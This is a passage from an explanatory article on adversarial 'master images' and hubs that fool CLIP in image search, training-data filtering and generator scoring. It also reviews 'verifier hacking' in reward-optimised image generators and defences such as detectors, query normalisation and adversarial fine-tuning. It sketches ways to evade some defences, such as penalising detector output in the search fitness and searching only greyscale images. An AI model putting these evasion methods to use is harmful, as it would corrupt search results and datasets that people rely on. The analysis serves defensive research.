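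## Consequences for retrieval and scoring, and the defences

A fooling image can do harm when software acts on a CLIP score before anyone looks at the image. Filters that select training data and scripts that grade image generators do this, and image search engines that accept uploads may too.

### Image search

Freiberger and colleagues describe several ways to misuse master images in a search engine. A censor could aim them at a list of banned topics to push the real results down. A seller could aim an advertisement at the names of competing brands, and a vandal could fill the results for many queries with unrecognisable textures. The attacker wouldn't have to break into anything, because a crawler may pick up an image from any public web page and many sites accept uploads without a person checking them.

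Freiberger and colleagues proposed these attacks but did not carry them out. They compared scores on paintings and ImageNet photographs and did not test a running search engine. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a real attack by adding hubs to Pinecone's example application. A hub appeared in the top five results for 31.7% of image queries, but the share of queries with the correct bird in the top five fell only from 52.7% to 51.8%. Getting an unwanted result near the top is enough for advertising but not for censorship, which requires pushing the correct results out.

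Censorship takes more images, because each one fills only one position in the results. To clear a first page of ten results, an attacker needs ten images that all outrank the real ones. Clearing the first page for 100 banned queries would take 1,000 ordinary adversarial examples, each made for one query, but ten master images could do it if each outranked the real images for all 100 queries. Zhang and colleagues inserted only one hub at a time, so their results don't show how well several would work together.

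The attacker may not need to query the search engine. Zhang and colleagues mention the retailer Wayfair, which uses embeddings from Google's Vertex AI. An attacker could send candidate images to Vertex AI and upload only the finished image to Wayfair.

### Filtering training data

A filter for training data keeps every image-text pair that scores above a threshold, so a fooling image doesn't have to outscore genuine matches, as it would in a search engine.

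The evolved ImageNet image has an average similarity score of about 0.30 with its 25 targeted labels and 0.27 with the other 975. DataComp's cut-off for the same type of model, ViT-L/14, was 0.243, so the image would have passed with a typical ImageNet label as its caption, even one the search never targeted. A meaningless picture could therefore enter a dataset many times with unrelated captions.

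This only compares published numbers, and the harm is less clear than in image search. A thousand false pairs would be a tiny part of a dataset of 400 million, and a curator who removes duplicate images would keep at most one of them. An attacker who wanted to teach a model something specific would probably use altered photographs, since the filter models are public and gradients are available.

### CLIP score as a measure and a reward

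Developers also use the CLIP score to compare text-to-image models and to pick the best of several generated images. On the CLIPScore scale, a well-matched picture gets about 0.75, but the best image Chen and colleagues optimised for ten painting captions would average about 1.65. A sensible measure of quality would not give one picture twice the score of a real "Mona Lisa" on that caption and nine others.

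Ordinary generators don't produce such images by accident, but a search for high scores pushes in that direction. Suppose the score is the sum of how well the picture really fits the prompt, $q$, and an error, $e$:

$$s = q + e$$

A search that keeps the highest $s$ favours images with a high $q$ and images with a high $e$. If both vary independently among the candidates and follow normal distributions, the share of the gain that comes from $q$ is on average

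$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With equal spreads, half the gain is real. A stronger search can reach images for which this no longer holds. If the candidates no longer resemble anything in the scoring model's training data, $e$ can grow far beyond its usual size, and further gains in score may bring no real improvement.

Ma and colleagues call this problem verifier hacking. Their improvement from selecting FLUX.1-dev images by CLIPScore looks less impressive next to their results for other scores. The table shows averages for 200 prompts. ImageReward is a model trained on human preferences, and the last row is for images selected by average rank on the three scores.

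| Score used to select images | CLIPScore | Predicted visual appeal | Language model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 5.79 | 84.29 |
| Predicted visual appeal | 0.69 | 6.38 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 5.68 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 5.81 | 87.09 |
| All three | 0.77 | 6.06 | 88.18 |

A developer who compared these methods by CLIPScore would choose the one that selects by CLIPScore, although Gemini 1.5 Flash graded two others higher. Gemini is a model, not a human grader, but tests of specific content support these grades. On a benchmark of prompts about colours, shapes and spatial relations, selection by CLIPScore improved scores in all six categories, and selection by ImageReward improved each score more.

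Jajal and colleagues, who evolved the starting noise, report each method's result only on the score it was maximising, so the rise in CLIP score doesn't show whether the pictures improved. They did notice a failure with a much cruder objective, minimising JPEG file size. One evolution strategy cut the average size of the best file to 18.3 kB, compared with 66.9 kB for random draws, but many of its images lacked important parts of the prompt.

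Gradient-based searches show the problem more clearly. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which changes a diffusion model's noise to raise a reward. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", DNO produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly. When the reward was for darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images, without the white cat in the prompt.

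*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not use the plain CLIP score as a reward, but its main rewards are based on CLIP. It describes HPSv2 and PickScore as CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences, and the aesthetic score as the output of a small network that takes CLIP features as input.

DNO already keeps the noise close to what the diffusion model expects. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different picture. Their own method penalises changes in the distribution of finished images:

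$$-r(x,c) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x \mid z, c)\,\|\,p(x \mid z_0, c)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $z_0$ the original noise and $z$ the optimised noise. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions of images differ, and the method estimates it from the diffusion model's outputs. On a set of animal prompts, MIRA's images had lower average rewards than DNO's, but when GPT-4o compared each method's images with unoptimised ones, MIRA's won more often. In a human study, MIRA won 80.30% of direct comparisons with rival methods such as DNO.

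Training the generator on a reward, instead of searching its inputs, can produce similar failures. In *GDRO* (2026), a program that reads text in images gave 0.50 to a picture with correct but slanted lettering, and the full score of 1.0 to one in which the text crowded out most of the detail. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), rewards based on human preferences often made the generator repeat the same styles and colours. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed this down, but runs with and without the penalty looked similar once they reached the same reward. Limiting how far the model moves may therefore only delay the problem if training continues.

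These failures are better documented than the attacks on search engines, and they don't require an attacker. A developer who wants better pictures can cause them by optimising one score for too long. Combining several scores seems to help (see the last row of the table), because the optimiser must then find an image that exploits errors in all of them at once.

### Detecting fooling images

A service can try to reject fooling images before they enter its database. Freiberger and colleagues trained a detector, the convolutional network VGG19, to distinguish master images from unaltered photographs. They made each master image by running 100 steps of projected gradient descent on a photograph against the small ViT-B/32 model, targeting 25 random ImageNet classes. The 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images were each split evenly between the two types. After one pass through the training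 set, the detector classified 99.01% of the test images correctly.

That is 99 mistakes in 10,000 images. Freiberger and colleagues don't say how many were false alarms. If half were, the detector would reject about 1% of ordinary photographs, or roughly 10,000 in a collection of a million to which an attacker might have uploaded only one master image.

The detector was also trained on only one kind of attack. It detects faint artefacts on photographs, while an evolved image is a grainy texture from edge to edge. A detector trained on such textures might identify them easily, but Freiberger and colleagues did not train or test one on evolved images.

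They also didn't test an attacker who takes the detector into account. If the detector reports a probability $p_{\text{det}}$ that an image is a master image, the evolutionary search can subtract it from the fitness:

$$F(z) = \min_k s(G(z), c_k) - \gamma\, p_{\text{det}}(G(z))$$

CMA-ES needs no other change. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much score the attacker will give up to avoid detection. This search might fail, but we can't tell from the 99.01% figure.

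Chen and colleagues' detector needs no training and uses the sensitivity of fooling images to greyscale conversion. It measures how much the scores change on average when the image loses its colour:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|s(x,c_i) - s(\mathrm{Gray}(x),c_i)\big|$$

The rule flags an image if its original score is high and both $D(x)$ and $D(x)/s(x)$ exceed their thresholds. Chen and colleagues tested it on photographs from 25 ImageNet classes and on copies optimised with their own gradient method. They report 91%, but call it accuracy in the abstract and precision in the results. Accuracy is the share of all images that the rule classifies correctly, while precision is the share of flagged images that are fooling images and doesn't measure how many the rule misses. They adjusted the thresholds using the score distributions from this experiment and don't describe a separate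 test set, so performance on new images could be worse.

The rule also requires a choice of captions to check, but when someone uploads a master image, the service has no list of the queries it targets. The service could instead store a second embedding for each image, computed from a greyscale copy, and compare both embeddings with each query as it arrives, which would double the storage.

Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily keep the score high and the greyscale difference low at the same time, but they did not test this. An attacker could get around the rule by searching only for greyscale images. Converting such an image to greyscale changes nothing, so $D(x)$ is zero and the rule never flags it. How high such an image can score is an open question, but an image can score normally without much colour. Picasso's nearly colourless "Guernica" gets 0.29 on its own caption,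 and an attacker's image would need only a slightly higher score to outrank it.

### Retraining with a token for unnatural images

Freiberger and colleagues also tried to teach the model to recognise unnatural inputs. They fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for one epoch and added two images to every batch of photographs. One was random noise passed through the Stable Diffusion decoder, and the other was an evolved fooling image. Both had the same special token as their caption, so the model could learn to match unnatural images with this token instead of a real label.

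After every training step, CMA-ES searched for a new fooling image by running one iteration against the updated model, starting from the best image so far. The model and the search were thus optimized against each other, much like the two networks in a GAN. With batches of 20 photographs, one pass through ImageNet gives the search about 64,000 iterations, more than the 50,000 in the original attack.

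After this training, noise and the original fooling image scored well below the average genuine photograph on the targeted labels. The defence helps retrieval only if scores on ordinary labels fall, because nobody searches for the special token and a high score on it wouldn't lower an image's rank for other queries.

But when Freiberger and colleagues ran a new evolutionary search on the retrained model, the resulting image scored about as well as genuine photographs on all the targeted labels. The model had probably learned to reject only one family of images, because each fooling image in training descended from the one before. A search from a new random vector could find a different family. Nguyen and colleagues' retrained digit classifier stayed vulnerable in the same way. Shifting the embeddings to narrow the modality gap was a better defence against new searches.

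### Normalising scores against typical queries

Query normalisation changes the ranking without changing the encoders. It comes from work on natural hubs and relies on a hub being close to many unrelated queries. Zhang and colleagues tested a version called QB-Norm on their adversarial hubs.

The service first collects a bank of typical queries and finds every image that ranks first for at least one of them. When a user's query has one of these images as its best match, the service replaces each image's similarity $s_j$ with

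$$\frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta p_{jk}}},$$

where $p_{j1}, \dots, p_{jK}$ are the image's similarities to its $K$ closest queries in the bank. An image that is close to many bank queries has a large denominator and drops in the ranking.

For example, with $\beta = 20$ and $K = 10$, a hub that has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to each of ten bank queries gets a new score of $1/10$. A genuine photograph that has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query but only 0.20 to each of its ten closest bank queries gets $e^{2.2}/10$, or about 0.90, so it now ranks above the hub.

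The table shows the results with ImageBind on MS COCO. A universal hub targets queries in general, a word hub targets captions that contain a particular word, and a cluster hub targets a group of captions with similar embeddings.

| Hub | Captions tested | First place, before | First place, after | Top ten, before | Top ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
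| Word | With the word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Cluster | In the cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Cluster | All | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

The defence works well against universal hubs. When a hub is present, it raises the share of captions for which the right photograph ranks first from 10.9% to 49.7%. It also improves ordinary search slightly, from 48.4% to 49.9% with no adversarial hub, because it pushes down natural hubs too.

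But the defence hardly affects cluster hubs on the captions they target. Zhang and colleagues divided 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters, an average of 25 each. A hub close to a few dozen related captions looks much like a genuine picture that suits all of them, so the bank provides little basis for ranking it lower. The defence even makes a cluster hub harder to notice, because it removes nearly all of the hub's first places on other queries but almost none on the targeted ones.

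Zhang and colleagues did not design any of these hubs to evade normalisation. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a narrower topic, which would suit someone who wants to censor one subject or advertise one product. A master image for ten painting titles might also evade normalisation, since it targets related captions.

Normalisation also takes a lot of computation to maintain. The bank has to represent what users search for, which could take millions or billions of queries, and every new upload has to be compared with it. A service that updates only at intervals does not correct for a new hub until the next update. Zhang and colleagues tested the stricter version, which recalculates after every upload. They also tried a variant that uses a small part of the bank and runs more than 100 times as fast. With this variant, the universal hub ranked first for only 3.3% of captions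 but stayed in the top ten for 45.2%.

### Transforming images before scoring

Another option is to compress, blur, recolour or slightly distort every image before encoding it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. This might work against an evolved image, given how much blurring a single square lowered its score.

These changes also remove details that help an encoder tell genuine pictures apart, so ordinary users get worse results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the right photograph ranked first for an average of 14.1% fewer captions after common transformations. An attacker can also apply the same transformations while making the hub. Hubs made this way still ranked first for 24.6% of captions with ImageBind, compared with 85.1% without a defence.

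A service could also require a high score from a second, unrelated encoder. Fooling images often transfer badly, so this might stop an attacker who knows only one encoder. An attacker who knows both could optimise against them together, much as Zhang and colleagues did with three encoders in their transfer attack.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning aims to make the image encoder less sensitive to small changes. At each training step, an attack alters the training photographs, and the encoder then learns to treat the altered copies correctly. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied this to CLIP with labelled photographs. For a photograph $x$ with the label $y$, the objective is

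$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log P_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum finds the change $\delta$ that makes the correct label least probable, and training adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to make that label probable again. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, removed the need for labels. They train the encoder $g_\theta$ to give each altered photograph the embedding that the original encoder $g_0$ gave the clean one:

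$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|g_\theta(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Both methods somewhat reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, particularly those from datasets not used in the fine-tuning. Keeping the new embeddings close to the original ones limits this loss. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such training suits retrieval, because an encoder must respond to small differences to tell similar pictures apart, and attackers exploit this sensitivity. They also object that researchers have mostly shown robustness on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, but this objection applies less to CLIP, which both Mao and Schlarmann fine-tuned on ImageNet.

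A more serious problem for fooling images is that both objectives cover only images within $\varepsilon$ of a training photograph, and the limits used in training were between 1 and 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Zhang and colleagues changed pixels by up to 16 to make their hubs, and Freiberger and colleagues altered photographs by up to 15. An evolved texture doesn't start from a photograph at all, so neither objective specifies what its embedding should be.

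Schlarmann and colleagues' objective also keeps the embeddings of real photographs roughly where they were, and their method leaves the text encoder unchanged. The caption embeddings are therefore as tightly clustered as before and the true matches score as low, so an image embedded near the centre of the captions would still score higher than the true matches. The fine-tuned encoder could stop the attack only if its lower sensitivity also made it harder to reach that centre with textures.

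Neither Freiberger and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues attacked an encoder fine-tuned in this way. A direct test would repeat the evolutionary search for 25 ImageNet classes on the original and fine-tuned versions of ViT-L/14, with the same number of scored images and several random starts. The evolved images' scores should be compared with the same encoder's scores for the genuine photographs, because a fine-tuned encoder that lowers all scores equally would be no harder to fool.
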